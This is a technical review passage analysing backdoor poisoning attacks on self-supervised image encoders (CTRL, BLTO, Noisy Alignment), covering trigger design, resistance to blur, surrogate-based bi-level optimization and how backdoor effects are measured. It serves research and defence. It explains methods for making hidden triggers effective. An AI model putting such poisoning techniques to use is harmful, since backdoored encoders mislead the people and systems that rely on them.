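Next, Yang and colleagues enlarged the squares to 2 by 2 pixels. This pattern repeats every 4 pixels, much like CTRL's wave at frequency 15, and a blur with σ = 1 leaves about 20% of its contrast. The ASR under the stronger blurs rose to between 51% and 71%. But they had also raised the number of poisons from 20 to 100, so the coarser pattern alone does not explain the increase. Without blur, and with only 20 poisons, the coarser pattern reached an ASR of just 33.9%, so it was much harder for the network to learn than the fine one.

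Yue and colleagues obtained a similar result when they smoothed the test images of a supervised classifier. Smoothing reduced the ASR of a trigger at frequencies 28 to 31 from 97.2% to 4.3%, but reduced that of their own lower-frequency trigger only from 91.0% to 86.1%. A trigger at still lower frequencies resisted smoothing about as well, but they had to make it stronger, and therefore more visible, before the classifier learned it.

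Both experiments used supervised classifiers, whose labels reward them for learning the trigger. The experiments show that longer waves survive smoothing, but not that an SSL encoder trained with blur would learn to use them. The MoCo v2 result from Yue and colleagues does not settle this. Blur is one of that method's usual augmentations, but they used the default settings of existing programs without listing them, so it is unclear whether their encoder was trained on blurred images.

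Sun and colleagues tested BLTO, their optimized trigger, against blur in self-supervised training. They had included blur among the augmentations when they trained the surrogate encoder. On ImageNet-100, the trigger's attack success rate was 98.6% when the victim trained without blur and 99.1% with it.

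## Why does the encoder tie the trigger to the target class?

An encoder can recognize a trigger without associating it with the target class. In CTRL, the attacker adds the trigger, a ripple, only to pictures of the target class, in this case trucks. The encoder has no labels to learn from and never sees a rippled frog during training, yet it gives rippled frogs the features of trucks. Li and colleagues attribute this to how contrastive learning matches two views of the same poisoned image.

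### The cross term

Their model treats the features of a triggered image as a weighted mix of the features of the picture, x, and those of the trigger, r:

f(x ⊕ r) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

Here x ⊕ r is the picture with the trigger added, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the trigger's weight. Training raises the similarity of the poison's two views, which is the dot product of their feature vectors. If x⁺ and r⁺ are the picture and the trigger as they appear in the other view, the similarity is

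(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The three parts compare truck with truck, ripple with ripple, and truck with ripple (the cross term). Training can raise the total by raising the cross term, which pulls the ripple's features toward those of trucks.

Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem by assuming alignment and uniformity, the two tendencies that Wang and Isola described. They write ε for the alignment error, the most by which the similarity of two views falls short of 1. It has nothing to do with the perturbation budget, which has the same symbol. The proof has three steps:

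1. Alignment makes the total at least 1 − ε.
2. The truck-with-truck and ripple-with-ripple parts can't exceed (1 − α)² and α², so the cross term must supply the remaining 2α(1 − α) − ε. It follows that f(x)·f(r) is at least 1 − ε/(2α(1 − α)).
3. Now add the trigger to a frog. Uniformity makes the features of frogs and trucks perpendicular on average, so only the trigger contributes to the rippled frog's similarity to trucks. That similarity is on average at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)).

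With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.48 at α = 0.5, peaks at 0.80 when α = 0.9, and drops to about zero at α = 0.99. At α = 0.99, the cross term can add at most 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198 to the similarity of the two views, which is less than the alignment error. The encoder can then match the views by the ripple alone, regardless of what the truck looks like.

Li and colleagues conclude that an overly strong trigger weakens its tie to the target class. The theorem doesn't prove this, because a falling lower bound only weakens the guarantee. The bound also ignores the frog's own class. At α = 0.5, the rippled frog's similarity to the original frog is about 0.5, so it is as close to frogs as to trucks, and a classifier could choose either.

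### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. Feature vectors must have length 1, but a mix of two different ones lies on the straight line between them, inside the sphere, and so is shorter than 1. If the mixing rule held exactly, the truck and the ripple would therefore need identical features, which follows without any argument about training.

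Li and colleagues say that the rule holds only approximately, so the mixed vector may be slightly shorter than 1. Near-perfect alignment keeps its length close to 1, because two vectors no longer than 1 can have a dot product of 0.98 only if each is at least 0.98 long. At α = 0.5, that length alone means the truck and the ripple have a similarity of at least 0.92. The proof's second step raises this bound to 0.96, but the assumptions already place the trigger close to the trucks.

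The third step applies the mixing rule to the frog, but the rule fits badly there because a half-and-half mix of two perpendicular unit vectors has a length of only 0.71. The proof also uses uniformity selectively. If every poisoned truck has a similarity of 0.96 to the ripple, any two of them have a similarity of at least 0.84, whereas uniformity would make different images perpendicular on average. Real encoders group trucks together, and the attack depends on this grouping, but the theorem does not explain it.

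Chen, Gui and colleagues saw CTRL's success rate decline late in training and suspected that uniformity was weakening the link between trigger and target class, consistent with Sun and colleagues' objection. However, the decline is not universal. In Li and colleagues' SimCLR experiments, the rate stayed above 75% as training increased from 600 to 1,000 passes through the data.

The attack's success depends on the SSL method, although the bound does not. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, retested CTRL on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate. The ASR was 97.9% for SimCLR, 93.2% for SimSiam, about 66% for BYOL and about 10%, or chance, for MoCo v2. They suggest that MoCo v2's slowly updated second encoder makes it less sensitive to the ripple. MoCo v2's usual blur is another possible cause. The cross term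 thus describes a pull during training that other parts of the training can cancel.

### Where triggered images land

To measure how closely the encoder ties the trigger to the target class, Li and colleagues took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten augmented views of each, or 80,000 views in all. They then added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all the classes and found the 100 views closest to each in feature space. The entanglement ratio is the share of these neighbors that belong to the target class. It extends the confusion ratio from *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), which measures how much the augmented views of different images overlap.

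As they strengthened the trigger in both the poisons and the test images, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell gradually back to 0. The ASR also rose and then fell, but it fell later. They explain the delay by the fact that a classifier divides up the whole feature space, so it still labels triggered images as trucks for a while after their features have moved away from those of real trucks.

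The agreement between the ratio and the attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence of a cause, because a nearest-neighbor classifier decides using neighbors like those behind the ratio, which makes the ratio almost a second measurement of the ASR. The drop at high trigger strength is more informative, because a backdoor that worked simply by detecting the trigger should not get worse as the trigger becomes easier to detect.

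Visible patches can produce the same closeness. Saha and colleagues plotted the features of patched images from ten classes, using a MoCo v2 encoder with "Rottweiler" as the target. The patched images lay near the Rottweilers in the backdoored encoder and were scattered in a clean one.

### How supervised backdoors differ

Li and colleagues also used CTRL's trigger to poison 1% of a supervised training set. The classifier reached an ASR of 100%, but in a two-dimensional plot the triggered images formed a cluster well apart from the target class. With SimCLR, the two groups overlapped. Supervised training only requires the last layer to assign both groups to the same class, so their features can stay far apart.

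*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) had already reported this difference for two attacks designed for supervised learning. Supervised training gathered the poisoned images into a separate cluster, while SimCLR left them near clean images of their true class. The paper concluded that self-supervised training can prevent backdoors. That conclusion is reasonable when the attacker relies on false labels, but CTRL poisons actual truck images, so the attacker wants them to stay near their true class.

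Separate clusters are common in supervised backdoors but not inevitable. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022) presented supervised attacks designed to avoid them.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They reversed the entanglement ratio, starting from clean target-class images and counting how many of their neighbors were poisons. In supervised networks, poisons were about as rare among the neighbors as images from any unrelated class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisons made up about 31% of the neighbors, roughly the same share as clean images of the target class. But some of this closeness would be expected if the poisons were target-class pictures, as they are in the attack itself. The earlier test is better evidence because it put the trigger on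 pictures of every class.

Supervised and contrastive backdoors also develop differently during training. In the supervised attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, sometimes reaching zero within the first few passes. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most supervised attacks, although poisons made with BadNets, a simple patch attack, sometimes lagged behind clean images. In the contrastive attacks, the two losses fell at about the same pace on all three datasets, which is a problem for filters that look for quickly learned images.

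Li and colleagues conclude that a contrastive encoder learns the backdoor and its normal task together. Part of the difference from supervised learning may come from the losses. A supervised network can bring the loss on a poisoned image to zero by detecting the trigger. SimCLR and MoCo must also distinguish each poisoned image from the others, and a trigger they all share doesn't help with that.

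They also cut a SimCLR encoder off at several depths and built a classifier on each shortened version. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and the ASR from 15.2% to 86.4%. They take this as a sign that the encoder extracts the trigger and the image's content together. The evidence is weak because they give no matching figures for a supervised network, where both numbers might also rise with depth.

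### Why a stronger trigger can fail

The clearest difference between the two kinds of backdoor is how they respond to a stronger trigger. In the supervised attacks, the ASR climbed to about 100% and stayed there. In the contrastive attacks it rose and then collapsed, and this happened with visible patches as well as ripples. These are the rates for a patch on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images:

| Width of patch | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
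|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Rates near zero are far below the 10% expected by chance. The encoder has evidently learned the large patches, but it places the patched images outside the target class.

Li and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which here measures how much the features of a triggered image reveal about the features of the same image without the trigger. In supervised networks, it dropped quickly to its minimum as the ripple grew stronger, while the attack kept working. In contrastive encoders, it declined gradually, and the ASR was highest while some of the information remained. The encoder can tie the trigger to truck features only if it still extracts those features from the poisoned image.

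*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, 2020) offers a likely reason. It used datasets with deliberately competing features to show that a small amount of easily learned information shared by both views can suppress or even prevent the learning of other features. A strong trigger is easy to learn and appears in both views of a poisoned image, so the encoder may match the views without learning anything about the truck.

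If so, a strong trigger is harmful in the poisons but should be safe at test time. One of CTRL's experiments supports this. Li and colleagues kept the poisons at strength 50 and raised the test-time strength from 50 to 250. The ASR increased from 36% to 99%, with no collapse in that range.

### Suppressing the original picture

At test time, the trigger has to overcome whatever the encoder extracts from the frog. Measurements suggest that a successfully backdoored encoder discards much of that information when the trigger is present. In a SimCLR encoder, Li and colleagues found that triggered images lay much closer to one another than the images of any clean class did. When Dai and colleagues added CTRL's trigger to images from outside the target class, the average cosine similarity between the images' features rose by 0.31 for SimCLR, 0.20 for SimSiam, 0.12 for BYOL and less than 0.01 for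 MoCo v2. The four methods rank in the same order by attack success rate.

Chen, Gui and colleagues make this suppression the center of their account. Let u be the feature vector of a target-class image, with length 1, and let v be the feature vector of a triggered image from another class. They split v into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it:

v = a u + v⊥, where a = v·u

The perpendicular part, v⊥, holds what the encoder extracted from the frog, along with anything else unrelated to the target. The similarity of the triggered image to the target is

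cos(v, u) = a / √(a² + ‖v⊥‖²)

An attacker can raise the similarity by increasing a, called alignment, or by shrinking v⊥, called compression. If a is 0.6 and v⊥ has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shortening v⊥ to length 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95 while a stays at 0.6.

When every vector has length 1, however, a² + ‖v⊥‖² = 1, so ‖v⊥‖ always shrinks as a grows. The split alone can't show that an attack needs a separate compression step, but it does help identify what CTRL's poisoned images lack. They are all trucks, so no pair of views trains the encoder to ignore a frog when the ripple is present.

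To test the idea, Chen, Gui and colleagues changed the training to pair a triggered picture of any class with a target-class picture, as if they were two views of one image. On ImageNet-100, the ASR was 96% to 99% with four SSL methods, compared with 34% to 70% for the visible patch attack. The features of triggered images also collapsed in the directions perpendicular to the target. The gain was less consistent on CIFAR-10. With MoCo v2, the ASR was 69.3%, compared with 67.6% for the patch attack. With SimCLR, it was 79.5%, slightly below CTRL's rate without blur.

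This test changes two things at once. It trains the encoder to ignore the original picture, and it guarantees that every malicious pair links the trigger to the target, which ordinary poisoning leaves to random cropping. Their experiment with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, gives a cleaner comparison. The ASR was 87.1% when they put the trigger on target-class pictures with target-class captions, and 100% when they put it on other pictures with the same kind of captions. This supports the compression explanation, although a caption works much like a label, so the result may not carry over to training on images alone.

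Noisy Alignment, a poisoning attack, achieves a similar pairing without control of training. It places a triggered picture beside a target-class picture in one wide image, so that random crops often produce one view of each. The attack success rate on ImageNet-100 ranged from 64.8% for SimCLR to 97.1% for SimSiam, but the poisoned images are visibly two pictures joined together.

An attack can also succeed without packing triggered images tightly together. In Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Noisy Alignment raised the average similarity among triggered images by 0.14 with MoCo v2 and by 0.38 to 0.56 with the other methods. BLTO, the optimized trigger, raised it by only 0.07 to 0.13, yet its ASR was above 90% with all four methods.

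## How is a trigger optimized against a surrogate encoder?

An attacker can train a surrogate encoder to imitate the victim's, then adjust the trigger until the surrogate gives triggered images the features of the target class. But the poisoned training images also contain the trigger, so every change to it also changes the encoder the victim will train. In BLTO, the attack by Sun and colleagues, the attacker therefore alternates between training the surrogate on images poisoned with the current trigger and improving the trigger against that surrogate.

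### One optimization problem inside another

Bi-level optimization is the general name for problems of this kind. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, define them as a pair of nested problems:

minimize F(u, w*(u)) over u, where w*(u) is the w that minimizes f(u, w)

Choosing the settings of a training program is a common example. The settings are u, the network's weights are w, the training loss is f, and the error on held-out images is F. An engineer has to train a network with a given choice of settings before scoring it, so training is the inner problem and choosing the settings is the outer one.

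Data poisoning has the same structure. The attacker chooses some of the training data, the victim trains a model on the data, and the attacker's success depends on the resulting weights. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, calls this the classical formulation of the problem.

### BLTO's objective

The outer variable in BLTO is not a fixed pattern. It is the set of weights ψ of a generator, a neural network g that takes a picture and returns a triggered version of it. The inner variable is the set of weights θ of the surrogate encoder f. Sun and colleagues write the problem as

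maximize over ψ: E S( f_θ(t₁(g_ψ(x))), f_θ(t₂(x_r)) )

subject to: θ minimizes E L_CL(x; θ) over the images x in D_b

Here S is the similarity between two feature vectors, t₁ and t₂ are random augmentations, and L_CL is the contrastive loss. In the outer problem, x is an image from a clean dataset D and x_r is a reference image. The poisoned dataset D_b consists of D and the triggered reference images, g_ψ(x_r).

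On CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target, D has 49,500 images and there are 500 reference images. In the inner problem, the attacker adds the trigger only to the 500 reference trucks, as in the real attack. In the outer problem, the attacker adds it to images from D, about 91% of which show other classes, and compares each with a clean truck. When the trigger is eventually used, it has to override whatever the encoder extracts from an image of another class, such as a frog. The outer problem simulates this use, while CTRL has no such step.

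The outer objective resembles BadEncoder's, but the attacker changes the trigger while holding the encoder fixed, rather than the reverse. This requires no access to the victim's training.

Both problems include the augmentations, so a trigger will score badly if cropping or color changes destroy it. The augmentations also include blur, and the finished trigger still had an attack success rate of 99% on ImageNet-100 when the victim used blur too.

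### The alternating algorithm

The attacker starts with an untrained generator and an untrained surrogate, and then repeats three steps:

1. Add the current trigger to the reference images and mix them with the clean dataset.
2. Hold the generator still and train the surrogate on a number of batches from this mixture, using the ordinary contrastive loss.
3. Hold the surrogate still, add the trigger to batches of clean images, and adjust the generator so that their features move closer to those of the reference images.

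After the last round, the attacker keeps the generator and discards the surrogate. The published algorithm subtracts the gradient of the similarity in step 3, which would push the features apart. Since the objective is to maximize similarity, the minus sign looks like a mistake.

Sun and colleagues trained the surrogate with SimSiam, using a ResNet-18 network for the two CIFAR datasets and the deeper ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100.

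The generator could easily learn to paint a truck over the frog, so the attacker clips its output to within ε = 8/255 of the original:

x′ = min( max( g(x), x − ε ), x + ε )

After clipping, the generator can produce any trigger pattern that changes each color value by at most 8. For example, if a pixel's blue value is 120, an output of 150 is clipped to 128 and an output of 60 is clipped to 112. The generator must run again at test time because each new image gets its own trigger.

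The attacker periodically discards the surrogate's weights and starts a new surrogate, but keeps the generator. Sun and colleagues say these restarts help the search escape local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves but that are not the best available.

In bi-level optimization, continuing from the previous round's weights, known as a warm start, saves a great deal of computation (*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, 2026). But Vicol and colleagues found that warm-started weights retain information about earlier rounds. In one example, the outer problem was to replace a dataset with two artificial points. The classifier was trained on the points as they moved, so it learned from many positions and could fit the whole original dataset.

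A surrogate that has trained on dozens of earlier triggers might respond to the latest one because of that earlier training. The victim's encoder trains on only the final trigger, so a fresh surrogate imitates it better. The ablation by Sun and colleagues does not cover the restarts, so how much they contribute is unknown.

### What the generator's update leaves out

A change to the trigger affects the outer objective in two ways. It directly changes the features that the current encoder gives to triggered images. It also changes the poisons, which changes the encoder that training produces, which changes the features again. If F now stands for the outer objective, the full gradient has a term for each effect:

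dF/dψ = ∂F/∂ψ + (dθ/dψ)ᵀ ∂F/∂θ

BLTO's algorithm uses only the direct term, ∂F/∂ψ. The other term requires dθ/dψ, which describes how the trained weights change with the trigger. Computing it exactly involves inverting the Hessian, a matrix with one second derivative for every pair of weights. For a network with 10 million weights, this matrix has 100 trillion entries.

Vicol and colleagues describe two common ways to approximate the response: differentiating backward through the training steps, and solving the equations for the response iteratively without writing out the Hessian. Both are computationally demanding, and *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) cites the same demands as the main obstacle to poisoning the data of agents that learn by trial and error. Other backdoor attacks also take the shortcut of leaving the response out. *HeteroHBA* (2025), an attack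 on networks that process graphs, alternates in the same way and states that no gradient passes through the surrogate.

An invented example shows how the shortcut can make an attack fail. Let u be the strength of a trigger and w the weight that the trained encoder gives to the target's own features when the trigger is present. Suppose that the attacker's success is u × w, and that training on stronger triggers reduces this weight, so that w = 1 − u. Success is then highest at u = ½, where it equals ¼. An attacker who treats w as fixed expects a stronger trigger to work better whenever w is above zero, and so keeps increasing u until it reaches 1, where w and the success are both zero. Retraining the encoder between steps doesn't help, because each step still ignores how changing u will change w.

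BLTO's limit of 8/255 prevents this kind of runaway. Its high success rates show that the shortcut can produce a working trigger, but not how close that trigger is to the best one. Vicol and colleagues found that different gradient approximations can lead to very different outer solutions, and nobody appears to have compared BLTO with a version that includes the response term.

A trigger can also overfit the surrogate. *Pick Your Poison* warns that optimization can drift toward solutions whose success the surrogate overestimates. High similarity in the surrogate's features is weak evidence that the attack works, so it needs testing on separately trained encoders.

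### Success rates at a 1% poisoning rate

Sun and colleagues trained such victim encoders with three SSL methods on each of three datasets. The surrogate was always trained with SimSiam, so only the last column shows victims trained with the same method as the surrogate.

| ASR of BLTO | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam (same method as the surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
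| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The match is imperfect even in the last column, because the surrogate trained with blur and these victims did not. Clean accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of an unpoisoned encoder's in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, SimSiam on CIFAR-10, it was 1.1 points lower.

Training the surrogate with the victim's own method gave the attacker no visible advantage. With a SimSiam surrogate, SimSiam victims had the lowest ASR of the three methods on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 91.5% when surrogate and victim both used SimCLR and 76.4% when both used BYOL. The choice of method therefore evidently affects ASR for reasons other than whether the two match.

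In the same experiments, CTRL reached only 24% to 35% on CIFAR-10 and 36% to 47% on ImageNet-100. The gap on CIFAR-10 probably overstates BLTO's advantage, because Sun and colleagues measured 32.2% for CTRL with SimCLR, far below the rates that Li and colleagues and Dai and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues attribute their lower figure to better training, since their encoders were more accurate than those of Li and colleagues. They may be right, but then the size of BLTO's lead depends on how the victim trains the encoder.

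Other groups have reproduced the CIFAR-10 result. Dai and colleagues measured attack success rates above 90%, and Chen, Gui and colleagues measured about 99% with five times as many poisons. However, the same trigger also succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on encoders with no backdoor.

The ImageNet-100 result is less certain. When Chen, Gui and colleagues ran BLTO on that dataset, the ASR was 77.6% for BYOL, 51.0% for SimCLR, 45.1% for MoCo v2 and 31.6% for SimSiam, the surrogate's own method. They used about 650 poisoned images, half as many as Sun and colleagues, who had poisoned the whole target class. They also trained a linear classifier instead of a nearest-neighbor one. Either difference could have lowered the rates, but a fall from 98.6% to 31.6% is large, and only one group has so far reported success rates near 100% on ImageNet-100.

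### Removing half of the method

To find out whether both problems matter, Sun and colleagues removed each in turn and attacked CIFAR-10 encoders again.

| ASR on CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.3% | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| Without the inner problem | 72.0% | 60.1% | 17.4% |
| Without the outer problem | 12.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| No backdoor | 10.0% | 10.4% | 10.1% |

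The full method's figure for BYOL is 97.2% here and 94.8% in the main results, apparently for the same experiment, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Without the outer problem, nothing trains the generator, so the trigger is an arbitrary change of up to 8 levels per color value. As expected, this trigger barely beats chance, which shows that not every faint, image-wide disturbance works as a trigger.

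The effect of the inner problem is harder to interpret. When it was removed, the attack lost 67 points against SimSiam, 37 against BYOL and 19 against SimCLR. The loss was largest for SimSiam, the method the attacker had simulated, which fits the idea that the simulation prepares the trigger for the victim's training. But Sun and colleagues do not say which encoder they optimized the trigger against after removing the inner training. If it was a poor encoder, or just a fixed one, the trigger may have failed for that reason.

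A surrogate trained on clean images with the same schedule and restarts would have been a better comparison. It would have shown whether the surrogate has to train on poisoned images or whether a succession of realistic encoders is enough.

Sun and colleagues tested another attack, Narcissus, which Zeng and colleagues designed in 2022 for supervised learning, and got very similar results. Sun and colleagues used one perturbation for all images and limited it to 32/255, four times BLTO's limit. The ASR was 73.0% for SimCLR, 58.6% for BYOL and 3.5% for SimSiam. Triggers produced without simulating contrastive training can thus do fairly well against SimCLR and BYOL, but SimSiam resisted them in both tests.

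### A pattern that varies with the image

Sun and colleagues attribute BLTO's success to the kind of trigger its generator learns. When they subtracted an original ImageNet-100 picture from its triggered version, they found a pattern with tentacle-like shapes covering the whole image. They think the pattern reflects the picture's content. Such a pattern would be hard to remove by cropping or blurring, would strengthen the cluster of target-class images, and would be penalized less by uniformity than a fixed pattern because it varies from picture to picture.

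The pattern clearly covers the whole image, which explains why it resists cropping, as with CTRL's ripple. The claim about content is less certain, because the target class in this experiment was the nautilus, a sea animal with tentacles, and the generator may have drawn features of the target rather than of the picture. A trigger made of target features would also explain why it can fool encoders that never trained on poisoned images. Comparing the triggers for a set of unrelated photographs could settle the question, which a single picture can't.

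Feature measurements give firmer support to the idea that BLTO brings triggered images close to the target. Sun and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs. After each epoch, they measured the similarity between the average feature vectors of the triggered images and the trucks, then divided it by the average similarity over all ten classes. BLTO kept this ratio high, while CTRL and the visible patch never reached a high value. Since the outer problem maximizes nearly the same quantity in the surrogate, this shows that the optimization carried over to a separately trained encoder.

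### Does uniformity weaken the backdoor?

Sun and colleagues also attribute the failure of earlier triggers to uniformity, since it weakens the association that alignment creates. A good trigger should therefore produce a low alignment loss and a *high* uniformity loss on the poisoned images.

The uniformity loss is higher when features are less spread out. For example, if the features of every pair of images have the same cosine similarity, Wang and Isola's formula with t = 2 gives a loss of −4 when that similarity is 0 (perpendicular features), −0.8 when it is 0.8, and 0 when it is 1 (identical features).

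Sun and colleagues tracked the alignment and uniformity losses on the poisoned images while the victim trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. BLTO, the most successful attack, had a lower alignment loss than CTRL and the patch, so its poisoned images were more consistent between views. Its uniformity loss was clearly higher, so the images were also less spread out. BYOL and SimSiam gave similar curves.

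Sun and colleagues read the alignment curve as evidence of a stronger tie between trigger and target, but it doesn't establish one, because the loss compares two views of the same poisoned image. An encoder that matched the views by the trigger alone and ignored the truck would also score well. The attack would then probably fail.

The uniformity curve does not show which is cause and which is effect. Uniformity may have spread out the other attacks' poisons and so weakened their backdoors, or a backdoor that works for some other reason may gather its poisons near the trucks, which by itself raises the loss. A trigger that varies between pictures does not obviously explain the higher loss either, because varied triggers should make the poisons easier to tell apart.

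In Dai and colleagues' SimCLR encoders, triggered images from other classes clustered more tightly under CTRL than under BLTO. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier measurement, which was of the poisoned images, but together they show that tight clustering is not a general sign of a successful trigger.

A direct test would hold the trigger fixed and vary the strength of uniformity. This seems feasible, because Wang and Isola trained good encoders by minimizing the alignment and uniformity losses directly, and an experimenter could change the weight of either one. The closest BLTO experiment tests SimCLR's temperature τ, which divides every similarity in the loss. Suppose that a poisoned truck has a similarity of 0.9 to one image in the batch and 0.1 to another. The loss pushes it away from the closer image e^(0.8/τ) times as hard as from the other, which is about 3 times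 at τ = 0.8 and about 3,000 times at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates the push on a poison's nearest neighbors, which are the images that the attacker needs to keep close.

BLTO's ASR fell from 81.9% at a temperature of 0.8 to 26.8% at 0.5, 12.2% at 0.2 and 10.2% at 0.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. This is what the uniformity account predicts. However, Sun and colleagues also list a temperature of 0.2 for the SimCLR experiment that introduces BLTO as a successful attack. The two results conflict unless the experiments differed in a way the paper does not mention, so the temperature test is suggestive at best.

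## Does an optimized trigger need the poisoned data at all?

On CIFAR-10, BLTO's trigger mostly works without the poisoned data. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that the trigger sent 80% to 90% of images to the target class even on encoders trained without poisoned images. Poisoning raised the rate to about 99%. On ImageNet-100, poisoning seems to have contributed more. BLTO's success rates therefore combine the effect of the backdoor with the effect the trigger already has on clean encoders.

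### Backdoors and adversarial perturbations

Training on poisoned images creates a backdoor, and a model trained only on clean images would not react to the trigger.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a model misclassify it, even though nobody has tampered with the model's training. The attacker usually has to find this change by optimization, whereas a backdoor trigger can be almost any pattern that the model will learn, such as a colored square.

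A victim can prevent the backdoor by removing every poisoned image from the training set, but this doesn't protect against an adversarial perturbation. An attacker with an effective perturbation doesn't need access to the training set.

The ASR on a poisoned encoder is the sum of three parts:

- **Chance:** the share of images without the trigger that a clean encoder's classifier puts in the target class.
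- **Adversarial effect:** the increase when the attacker adds the trigger and the encoder is still clean.
- **Backdoor effect:** the further increase when the encoder has trained on the poisons.

The visible patch and CTRL's ripple have almost no adversarial effect, since both scored at or near chance on clean encoders. Neither was optimized against an encoder, but BLTO's trigger was.

### Why BLTO could find an adversarial perturbation

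BLTO trains a generator to give triggered images the features of the target class in a surrogate encoder. Adversarial attacks that poison no training data use nearly the same procedure. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats training a generator against a surrogate as one of the main ways to make adversarial images that also fool other models. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) targets features because an image whose features fit those of a class will probably be classified as that class.

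The closest relative of BLTO is TTP, which Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. Sun and colleagues refer readers to TTP's code for the design of their own generator. TTP works as follows:

1. Take a network that has already been trained on clean images, and freeze it.
2. Pass ordinary images through the generator and clip the results to a perturbation budget, as BLTO does.
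3. Compare the frozen network's features for these images with its features for pictures of the target class.
4. Adjust the generator to bring the two sets of features closer together, and repeat.

The attacker needs about 1,300 pictures of the target class and no labels. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested them on four other clean 1,000-class networks. These networks classified between 78% and 82% of the altered images as the target class. The method also worked when the frozen network was a MoCo encoder trained without labels.

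BLTO's outer problem has the same goal. The main difference is that BLTO keeps training its surrogate on poisoned images, so the generator can succeed in two ways. The objective equally rewards a pattern that the surrogate has learned to associate with trucks and one that any encoder would represent as a truck.

Some of BLTO's other features may favor the second outcome. Naseer and colleagues found that augmenting the images while training the generator made their perturbations transfer much better, and BLTO does this too. Training against four ResNets instead of one also raised their success rate on three other networks from 78–82% to 90–94%. BLTO periodically replaces its surrogate, so its generator also has to fool a series of different encoders. Just after each replacement, the new surrogate has had little time to learn the trigger, which favors patterns that work without a backdoor.

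This argument shows only that BLTO could find an adversarial perturbation. TTP's success rates do not apply to BLTO because TTP allowed perturbations twice as large as BLTO's limit of 8/255. We would need to test BLTO's trigger on clean encoders to know whether it fools them.

### The test on clean encoders

Chen, Gui and colleagues made this measurement when they compared BLTO with their own attack, Noisy Alignment. They attribute the 80% to 90% success rate on clean encoders to strong target-class content in BLTO's poisons. They then "normalized" BLTO's success rates by the rates on clean encoders, which lowered BLTO's results to 9–18% on CIFAR-10 and 23–47% on ImageNet-100.

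They do not give the formula, but their CIFAR-10 figures rule out dividing one rate by the other, since a corrected figure of 13.1% would then require a clean-encoder rate of over 700%. Subtraction fits well. It implies clean-encoder rates of 81% to 90%, in line with the range they report. The table shows what subtraction would imply in each case. The last column gives the increase as a share of the most that poisoning could add, which is 14 points if the clean rate is 86%.

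| Dataset and SSL method | Corrected ASR | Implied ASR on a clean encoder | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 13.1% | 86.0% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 9.1% | 90.3% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 17.7% | 81.4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 15.6% | 83.1% | 92% |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 34.0% | 11.1% | 38% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 47.1% | 30.5% | 68% |
| ImageNet-100, SimSiam | 23.1% | 8.5% | 25% |
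| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 33.8% | 17.2% | 41% |

One other formula, which subtracts the clean rate and then divides by the rate after poisoning, fits about as well. On CIFAR-10 the choice hardly matters, because the rate after poisoning is close to 100%. On ImageNet-100, however, the second formula would imply clean-encoder rates of 24% to 41%, and poisoning would have added only 7 to 37 points. The clean-encoder rates for ImageNet-100 would settle which formula is right, but Chen, Gui and colleagues do not report them.

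### Is the correction fair?

A fair way to measure what an attacker gains by poisoning is to compare the trigger's success rates with and without poisoned data and take the difference. If a trigger already works on 86% of images without poisoning and on 99% with it, poisoning adds 13 percentage points.

When a trigger already works on most images without poisoning, subtracting that success rate from the rate with poisoning gives a misleading measure of the backdoor's strength. With BYOL on CIFAR-10, poisoning reduced the share of images on which BLTO's trigger failed from 9.7% to 0.6%. That is a gain of 9.1 percentage points out of a possible 9.7, so the encoder evidently learned something from the poisoned data.

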